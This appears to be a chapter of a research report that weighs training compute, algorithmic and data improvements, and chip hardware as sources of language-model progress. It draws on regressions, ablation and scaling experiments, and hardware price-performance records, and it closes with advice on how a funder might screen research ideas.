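The word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), noted that the statement is compatible with larger totals for Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable. He had earlier guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and he halved his estimate of the hardware involved in response to the disclosure.

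Kaplan's statement is based on internal records that no outside researcher has. Anthropic did not publish each model's training compute, so outsiders cannot use those records to repeat the calculation by Mertens and colleagues.

### Why the two accounts disagree

Errors in the public estimates of training compute probably explain much of the disagreement. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues used a figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own estimates for proprietary models. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a fortieth of that, although some of them were far more capable than GPT-4.5. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis by the research institute MIRI, put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

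The next table shows how much of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 the regression would attribute to compute under each estimate of compute's effect. The second row uses the smaller estimate, found among large models.

| Effect of ten times the compute | GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ | GPT-4.5 at 2 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (all models) | 115% | 75% |
| 0.47 (large models, major developers) | 68% | 44% |

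These calculations are rough, because changing the compute figures would also change the fitted effects. Still, two defensible choices are enough to lower compute's share of the improvement from more than 100% to less than 50%.

Mertens and colleagues knew of this problem and repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates. The best model in that analysis is DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2%. Compute accounts for 1.5 of the rise of about 1.8 in log-odds, so the conclusion seems to hold.

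But this check also has a problem with its compute figures. It puts V3 at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, whereas Epoch AI estimates only 3.8 × 10²⁴ for V3.2-Exp, a later version that DeepSeek built by training V3 further. The formula gives the higher figure if one counts all 671 billion of V3's parameters, but V3 uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and training compute depends on the parameters in use. With Epoch AI's figure, compute grew less than fivefold between Llama 2 70B and V3, which explains around 0.5 of the 1.8. Refitting the whole regression with corrected figures would change this number, but the check is much less reassuring than it looks. The same error may explain why DeepSeek ranks so low for efficiency despite its reputation for it.

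The regression also leaves out reasoning models, which developers train with heavy reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because the study's data don't cover the compute these models use while answering. Adding them back lowers the estimated contribution of compute to frontier progress, though compute remains the largest factor.

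Leaving out models such as o1 also changes which model counts as the frontier. GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample by Mertens and colleagues, was unusually large, but it was not the best model in the world at the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives it a capability of 2.09, compared with 2.28 for o1, which OpenAI released earlier.

机器之心 reported figures that show how much reinforcement learning can add. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

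| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but were much more capable, while GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss and still scored below both o1 and o3. Across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, the capability index rose from 130 to 140.5 while loss stayed at 0.279.

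It is debatable whether these gains count as algorithmic progress. Reinforcement learning needs compute for training and a supply of problems to train on, and reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute when answering all arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Kaplan's "algorithmic progress" may therefore include some gains from extra computing time, which customers pay for.

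The two accounts also cover different years. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Mertens and colleagues' sample covers only the first year of that faster growth. Epoch AI also reported in its newsletter that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. If both accounts are right, compute's share of progress must have fallen since the sample ended.

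The choice of benchmark matters less. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on hard mathematics problems. Shared progress was worth a factor of 11 there instead of 7.5, but compute still explained about 73% of the best model's performance. Both analyses used the same compute estimates and left out the same reasoning models, so their agreement doesn't settle the dispute.

Kaplan's account better describes progress since 2025, at least at Anthropic. Compute was probably also a major cause of frontier progress between 2022 and early 2025, but the evidence does not support a figure as high as 80 to 90%.

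### Catching up and moving the frontier

Some of the fastest estimates measure catch-up progress, which MIRI's analysis distinguishes from algorithmic progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached, while frontier progress determines how much further the best models could go with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the efficient later models exist. Measuring frontier progress directly would mean training a model with old methods and today's compute, which hardly anyone has a reason to do.

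MIRI combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on an index of ten benchmarks by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each score, it found the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median line shows compute falling by a factor of 16 each year. An average weighted toward the lines MIRI considered most informative shows a factor of almost 60. At those rates, the compute needed to match an existing model halves every two or three months.

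In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that the result was mainly due to two inefficient early models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Meta and xAI are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute on these models to make up for weaker methods, so any later model would look efficient by comparison. When the author reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57× to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim.

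Estimates of how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score is falling vary widely with the score chosen. One trend line, for scores of 45 and above, starts with Grok 3 and falls 30,000-fold a year, while another, for scores of 20 and above, falls 8.6-fold a year. The data also leave out models whose training compute is secret, including o1, which reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute. If it did, the line that starts with Grok 3 begins too high and the measured fall is too steep.

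Benchmarks raise further doubts because later developers may train specifically for popular tests or accidentally include leaked test questions in the training text. Reasoning models can also reach a given score with less training because they use more compute for each answer, so training compute no longer measures all the compute used. Taking other evidence into account, the author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. The critic's prediction was fairly close, at a roughly 13-fold fall for one capability level. Both thought that a factor of three was too low for catch-up progress.

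Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers know that the goal is reachable, often know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on text that the leading model wrote. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found at the 15% mark is an example of catch-up. The figure covers only the training of Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original.

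With the caveats above, rates like 16 or 60 are encouraging for a funder who wants cheap access to existing abilities. They provide little information about how to improve the best models, since much of the saving may exist only because someone else first paid for a frontier model.

### The case for better data

Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Its best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs, and the changes in architecture seem unlikely to account for so large a gain.

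Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI presents, thinks most of the gain came from data. Early developers trained on raw web pages. Later developers filter those pages heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully, and add synthetic text written to teach the skills they want. Spending on data is consistent with this view. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has more than $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

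Training on another model's output can produce especially large gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute that Google used to train BERT. A regression on training compute would count the saving as algorithmic progress, even though much of it came from earlier compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dropped such models for this reason.

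Data may also explain part of what Mertens and colleagues call a company's secret sauce. Microsoft, which has one of the highest efficiency ratings in their study, makes the Phi models, Millidge's main example of gains from synthetic text. The study's regression has no variable for data quality, so any advantage Microsoft gets from data would be attributed to the company itself.

Patel and Han's experiments directly separate the effects of data and model design. Their oldest text collection contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest drew on scrapes of the whole internet, from which a trained filter selected the pages most likely to improve a model. The benefits of better data and better model recipes were mostly independent, so developers did not need a particular recipe to benefit from better data.

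The two measured factors multiply to a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. Data accounts for two-thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The rate is well below the three to six times a year in the statistical studies. The difference could be because experiments on small models can miss gains that appear only at large scale, and because these experiments left out unpublished methods, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

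Their result supports Millidge's view that data is important in early training, but it can't show that data fully explains the faster estimates. Epoch AI also points out that some studies still find very fast progress after trying to exclude imitation and synthetic data. It thinks data and scale-dependent innovations both matter, and that neither is clearly enough alone.

### From past shares to marginal returns

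Even a perfect version of these regressions would give a funder the return on compute but not the return on research spending. In the equation by Mertens and colleagues, ten per cent more training compute adds about 0.8 percentage points to the score of a model at 50%, and a developer can look up the cost of the extra compute. The data contain release dates but no research budgets, so they can show that shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5 but not whether it cost $100 million or $10 billion.

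The regressions also treat compute and algorithms as separate causes, although researchers need compute to find better algorithms. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so a company that halved its research compute and kept all its staff would make about 27% less software progress. A regression on released models would attribute that loss to weaker algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also assumes that investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress. If this effect is strong, algorithms could account for the largest share of past progress even if the best way to improve them was to add compute for experiments.

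The historical average for gains in training efficiency includes some that new funding can't repeat. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that developers trained Transformers with the wrong balance between model size and amount of text until 2022, when correcting the balance made training more efficient.

The regressions don't measure the effect of hardware research, because they treat a doubling of training compute the same whether it comes from renting twice as many chips or from using chips that are twice as fast.

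## Controlled experiments on algorithms and architectures

A regression on released models cannot show which innovation produced a gain, because each new model differs from earlier ones in many ways. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing models that differ in one known respect. In an ablation, researchers remove one component from a working model, or swap it for an older version, and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. An ablation at a single model size gives one compute-equivalent gain. In a scaling experiment, researchers train each design at several sizes and compare how steeply loss falls as compute grows, which can show whether the gain changes with compute.

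### Small gains from single changes

Gundlach and colleagues used both methods on the main innovations in language models up to 2023. They ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about ten thousand times fewer than DeepSeek's V3 uses for each token. They trained each altered version at several learning rates, which set the overall size of the training steps, and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

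| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW (a variant of Adam) instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

None of the tested changes to normalisation, position encoding or the activation function doubled efficiency. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking out of control. Position encoding marks each word's position in the text, and the activation function is the non-linear step in each layer.

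The gains from separate changes also don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer that reverted four components at once to roughly their 2017 versions. Multiplying the individual gains suggests that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33 (or 2.7 when comparing single training runs instead of fitted trends). For the whole set of changes, including the move from LSTM to Transformer, multiplication gives 21.7, but the measured figure was 7.9. They attribute the gap to how well the parts of a design suit one another. An old component probably performs worse in a modern model than it did in its original one, so swapping a single component exaggerates how much it contributed. A funder who multiplies the gains promised in separate grant applications will overestimate the total for the same reason.

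The 3.7-fold gain from model recipes that Patel and Han measured in somewhat larger runs is similarly modest, at about 1.24 times a year.

### An advantage that grows with compute

For the scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They fitted the usual scaling law, A · C^(−a), to the reducible loss.

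| Design | A | a | Fall in removable loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14% |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19% |

The two Transformers have almost the same slope, so the changes made since 2017 help by a roughly constant factor. The LSTM's slope is clearly shallower, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gap between the Retro Transformer and the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues put that gap at about 77 times at 2017 levels of compute. They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and broke down progress since the LSTM as follows.

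| Source of gain | Factor at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The statistical estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total.

If this account is right, some measured algorithmic progress requires no new ideas. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, and that growth alone widens a Transformer's lead over the LSTM by around 60% a year. The same sequence of models would show no algorithmic progress if measured against an ordinary Transformer instead of an LSTM. Like most statistical work, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that gains are the same at every scale and leaves testing this to future research.

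This also implies that developers with little compute have gained much less from algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of it may have brought only a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips.

### Splitting compute between model size and text

The second scale-dependent change in this account required no new component. Training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27.

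Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that as training compute increases, a language model's size and the amount of text it is trained on should grow at about the same rate. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times as much text, and Chinchilla performed better (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

To calculate what the mistake cost, Gundlach and colleagues took the DeepMind team's fitted loss as the truth:

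L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a budget of 10²² operations, the two rules then give very different models.

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 41 billion | 40 billion | 0.54 |
| Chinchilla | 5 billion | 320 billion | 0.45 |

A developer following the Chinchilla rule could reach a removable loss of 0.54 with about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, so the better split cuts the computation needed by a factor of 3.4. The same formulas give almost no gain at 10¹⁹ operations, a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ and about 18 at 10²⁴.

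Later researchers traced Kaplan's result to the small size of the models, a count that left out some parameters, and a fixed-length warm-up phase. The two rules nearly agree at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, and the error becomes expensive only when developers apply Kaplan's rule to much larger models. Researchers therefore held a mistaken view of large models for two years because of careful experiments on small ones.

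### How far to trust the reconstruction

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from small experiments over about five orders of magnitude. Their fitted lines match the data closely, but only over a narrow range, and the trend may not continue beyond it. When they make the difference in slope between LSTM and Transformer 25% smaller or larger, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total of 3,360 becomes 485 or 35,860. Their conference abstract gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. The 88% share is more robust than the total, because the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all of these variations.

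The result also depends on how good the LSTM was. It had a single layer, which beat two layers at every size tested. But engineers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope. On the other hand, every model in the study read passages of only 128 tokens, so the experiments couldn't show how well Transformers draw on distant parts of a long text, which is one of their main strengths.

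The historical part is uncertain too, because nobody knows how many developers actually followed Kaplan's rule before 2022.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They judged from the literature that better text gave a gain of up to 3-fold, but left this out of their total because they considered it too uncertain. The 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured would more than close the remaining gap with the statistical estimate if it held at large scale, but it may not. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering the text helped at small amounts of compute and hurt at large ones.

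The experiments also leave out everything after pretraining. According to one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, more than any single ablation result. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale as well, though nobody has measured this cleanly. A model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce the success, and the performance of small models levels off much lower than that of large ones. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress since 2024, so the 88% figure is evidence about pretraining up to 2023 and a weak guide to what a company should fund now.

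### Innovations that need large compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little, or even hurt, until the model is large. The team added several innovations to small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and measured the gain at two sizes. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

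| Innovation | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

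Attention is the Transformer's central step. Sparse attention lets each position draw on only some of the earlier positions, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing stored information between parallel copies of the step. FlashAttention cut training time for the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes, but its gain is about 1 by definition because gain is counted in operations and FlashAttention leaves their number unchanged.

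These results only partly support the two classes. The "independent" gains shrank by about half when the model doubled in size, so they also depend on scale. The "dependent" changes only matched the baseline, so their advantage in large models is inferred from other research. The last two rows also deserve little weight because their figures are inconsistent. In the larger model, both forms of attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain above 1 by the paper's definition.

 

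The papers that introduced each innovation give better evidence for the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent gains. The first Transformer matched the best earlier translation system with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of more than 20-fold, and a larger version gained about 50-fold. Sanderson and colleagues estimate gains of 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention, 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, and only about 1.7-fold each for layer normalisation and rotary encoding. If these gains multiply, the compute-dependent innovations (the Transformer, sparse attention and mixture-of-experts) account for 86 to 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar share, but their ablations also give reason to doubt that the gains multiply.

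The Chicago study uses DeepSeek-V3 as its worked example. V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 matched or beat, took 30.84 million on the faster H100, about 11 times as many. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which splits part of each layer into many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It also compresses what it stores about earlier text and does much of its arithmetic at lower precision.

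Sanderson and colleagues use this ratio of 11 as their upper estimate for mixture-of-experts, but warn that the two models also differed in their chips and several other methods. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token and V3 uses about 37 billion, which is also a ratio of 11. Sparse use of parameters could therefore explain nearly all of the saving, if the two models trained on similar amounts of text. It can't by itself explain why V3 was just as good, which may be largely due to better data. Google's Switch Transformer allows a cleaner comparison, because it used the same compute per token as an ordinary model and trained about 7 times as fast.

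At $2 per chip-hour, V3's final run would cost about $5.6 million. This is cheap for a company but more than most university groups can afford, and it excludes the experiments that led to the design. Josephson (2025) notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that V3's most valuable innovations work best at large scale. He concludes that having large amounts of compute is a research advantage in itself, because it lets a laboratory test ideas that look useless at small scale.

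### The search for new architectures

Most proposed improvements to the Transformer have not lasted. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google re-implemented many published modifications in one codebase and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase, which suggests that many reported gains came from details of the original implementation. Some gains have held up in more recent tests with much larger models and more careful baselines.

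Mixture-of-experts has the best record. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models for the Chinese company Ant Group. They found that the advantage over an ordinary "dense" model grows as the share of parameters in use falls and as compute rises. From these runs they predicted a more than sevenfold gain in compute efficiency at 10²² operations. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.

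This result matters for the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, who counted mixture-of-experts as a constant gain of 2. Using a scale-dependent gain of 7 instead would raise their total to about 12,000 and the scale-dependent share to 97%, though few models in 2023 used such an efficient design. In theory, the gain could be constant or depend on scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds that adding experts sometimes mainly changes the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent.

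Other researchers have tried to replace attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models and linear-attention models carry forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, as an LSTM does, but they can be trained in parallel. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared three such designs with Transformers in 64 training runs, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on one to two trillion tokens.

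The best linear model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.2 on 13 standard benchmarks, and the best Transformer averaged 67.7. But the linear models were much worse at recalling facts from their input. Allen-Zhu gave the models five people's birth years, mixed in 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. Both of the larger Transformers answered correctly more than 97% of the time, while no linear model of that size exceeded 68.2%. A funder relying on the benchmark average would have backed the linear design and missed this weakness.

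The same experiments tested Canon layers, which Allen-Zhu designed to give each position direct access to the three positions before it. They increase the parameter count by less than 0.2%. At 8 billion parameters, a Transformer with Canon layers matched the ordinary Transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after training on about 28% fewer tokens, a 1.4-fold gain in data efficiency.

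Hybrid models keep some attention layers and replace the rest. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with linear ones. Over a training run of up to six trillion tokens, the hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer, making it about 1.5 and 2.0 times as token-efficient on the two measures. It also handled long texts better, but did slightly worse on some coding and mathematics tests that were not used during development.

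These gains may shrink in commercial use. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because it is cheaper to run. *Complex KDA* (2026) reports that, at small scales, this extra training reduced the advantage of recurrent and hybrid models over the Transformer, though the fitted exponents do not clearly show the decline.

Nothing since 2017 has matched the gain from the Transformer, which also suited existing chips. Mixture-of-experts comes closest. Newer designs offer gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a developer can probably combine them with mixture-of-experts, though without getting the full gain.

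### What small trials can and cannot screen

Gains from research on algorithms therefore vary greatly in size. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI companies often find gains of a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10. Matching a single tenfold gain would take thirteen gains of 1.2, even if they multiplied perfectly.

Small trials can miss large gains. In an earlier study of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a typical academic scale, the benefit of Canon layers was smaller than the random variation between runs. With at least ten times as many tokens and better text, the Transformer with Canon layers did better in every matched pair. Small trials can also overstate gains. Allen-Zhu cites research on new optimizers with claimed savings of 29 to 50%. Once the older method was well tuned, one leading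 group of these optimizers saved at most 9%.

The main reply, made by Davidson, is that cheap trials still weed out most failures and researchers can extrapolate from the rest. Gundlach and colleagues' own work supports this, since their final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, an old Nvidia model, and still revealed the Transformer's steeper slope. Allen-Zhu had also used artificial tasks and models under 100 million parameters to predict several of the large-scale results, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run.

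Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one such laboratory, the AI developer Reflection, tests proposed changes. Reflection tries each change on a "ladder" of models with 0.3 to 6 billion active parameters before using it in one with 23 billion. It adopts the change if efficiency improves reliably across these sizes, and treats differences under 5% as noise. Tests on models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters provided little useful information.

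A funder can use the cost of such a ladder to help set the size of a grant. Beam's final run used about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. If the ladder keeps that ratio, a test at 0.5 billion parameters takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or $3,000 of chip time at the prices used earlier. A test at 6 billion takes 2.2 × 10²³ operations and costs about $440,000.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million and a hundred ideas, one of which is a breakthrough. It can afford 22 tests at the larger size, so choosing ideas at random gives it a 22% chance of finding the breakthrough. Screening all hundred at the smaller size costs only $0.3 million and still leaves enough for 22 large tests. The screen improves the odds if it ranks ideas even slightly better than chance, and worsens them only if breakthroughs tend to perform worse than ordinary ideas at the smaller size.

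Scale-dependent innovations can look that way, so the foundation should not rank ideas by their gain at a single small size. It could test each idea at two or three sizes and favour those whose gain grows with size, including some that still lose to the baseline. Slopes measured on small models can also mislead, as Kaplan's rule shows, which is a reason to keep a few of the large tests for ideas chosen on theoretical grounds.

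## Records of how computing hardware has improved

Epoch AI calculates price-performance by dividing the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Between 2023 and 2025 this ratio rose by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth since the early 2010s has been slower, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years, or rising 32% a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A test with 6 billion active parameters costs about $440,000 in chip time at the prices used above. If rents fell as fast as the price of chip performance did between 2023 and 2025, the same test would cost about $200,000 two years later.

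Leading chips also do about 40% more computation per watt each year. Computation per dollar grows at close to the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it used to, and total electricity use rises with spending. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
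| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 2023–2025 |
| Performance per watt, leading chips | 1.4× | long-run average |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | since 2015 |
| Computing power sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Total installed computing power | 3.3× | since 2022 |

The last two rows differ because sales surged in 2023, growing roughly sixfold by Epoch AI's estimate. The installed total is the sum of past sales, so its growth rate will gradually fall towards 2.5 if sales keep growing at their current rate.

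### Better chips or more chips

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The computing power of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 each year, so better chips seem to account for half of the growth.

But better chips also cost more. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as its P100 did in 2016. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of leading systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, which leaves a factor of only 1.3 for performance per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, extra spending accounts for 70% of the growth and better value for 30%. This second split is more useful to a funder because it separates the effect of spending from the effect of chip development.

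The split changes a lot from year to year. The following figures for all AI chips are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates.

| Growth over the previous year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 3.1× | 1.6× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23× | 1.91× |
| Computing power bought | 3.8× | 3.1× |
| Share due to performance per dollar | 15% | 57% |

In 2024 most buyers still bought the H100 and the closely related H200, so growth came from buying more of them. In 2025 they switched to the Blackwell generation. Better value accounts for about 35% of the growth over the two years, close to the figure for supercomputers. The 2025 figure may be somewhat high, since Epoch AI estimates that newly installed computing power grew by a factor of 2.7 that year when it counts only 8-bit operations.

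Part of a chip's price is profit. A dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys about 2.5 times as much peak performance as one spent on Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI warns that this comparison overstates Google's advantage, because Google pays its manufacturing partners for its chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. More competition between chip makers could therefore raise price-performance without any new research.

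Peak speed also doesn't measure some improvements. A chip running an AI agent spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A funder who looks only at peak speed would undervalue research on memory and links between chips.

### A decade of gains on a single chip

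The best-known breakdown of these gains comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), the slides for one of his talks, listed the sources of a 1,000-fold gain in ten years. Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extended the list to the Blackwell B200, bringing the gain to about 5,000-fold in twelve years.

| Source | Gain to 2023 | Gain to 2024 | Share of the 2024 total (logarithmic) |
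|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 | 41% |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| Two dies in one package | none | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% |

The latest improvement came from halving the number of bits in the number format again, a slightly better manufacturing process and a second piece of silicon. Specialised instructions and sparsity added nothing further.

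Shorter number formats save energy because a multiplication circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Halving the number of bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Nvidia designed its 2012 chip for graphics and scientific computing, so it worked in 32 bits, whereas its newer Blackwell chips can work in 4.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. In a talk, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally described two ways to make better use of them. Most numbers in a neural network lie close to zero, so the software clips the few large ones and concentrates the 16 values where most numbers fall. It also gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, which raises storage to 4.5 bits per number. Dally says the resulting accuracy is close to that of an ordinary 6-bit format.

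The factor of 32 is debatable, however. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 would give only a factor of 8. The B200's specifications fit that rule for the last halving, with 10 quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits and 20 quadrillion at 4. The energy per multiplication falls faster than that, but a chip also has to move the numbers, and the energy needed to move them falls only in proportion to the number of bits.

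Specialised instructions save energy because each one does more arithmetic for the same overhead. Fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does, in an older manufacturing process that Dally uses for comparison.

| Instruction | Energy for the arithmetic | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 1.5 pJ | 95% |
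| Four multiplications and additions | 6 pJ | 83% |
| Small matrix product, 16-bit | 110 pJ | 21% |
| Small matrix product, 8-bit | 160 pJ | 16% |

Dally puts the overhead in current Nvidia chips at about 11%. Removing all of it would improve efficiency by about 12%, so little improvement is left to gain from reducing overhead.

The manufacturing process contributed a factor of 3 in performance per watt as Nvidia moved from "28-nanometre" to "4-nanometre" production. Dally points out that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, not the factor of seven implied by the names. This accounting probably understates manufacturing's contribution a little, because denser chips also gave Nvidia more room to implement its other ideas. Its 2012 chip had about 7 billion transistors, while each B200 die has about 104 billion, and the matrix units need many of them.

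Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. After training a network, developers can set many of its smallest weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. Nvidia's hardware requires exactly two zeros in every group of four weights. Skipping them doubles its nominal speed. Pilz and colleagues leave this doubling out of their figures.

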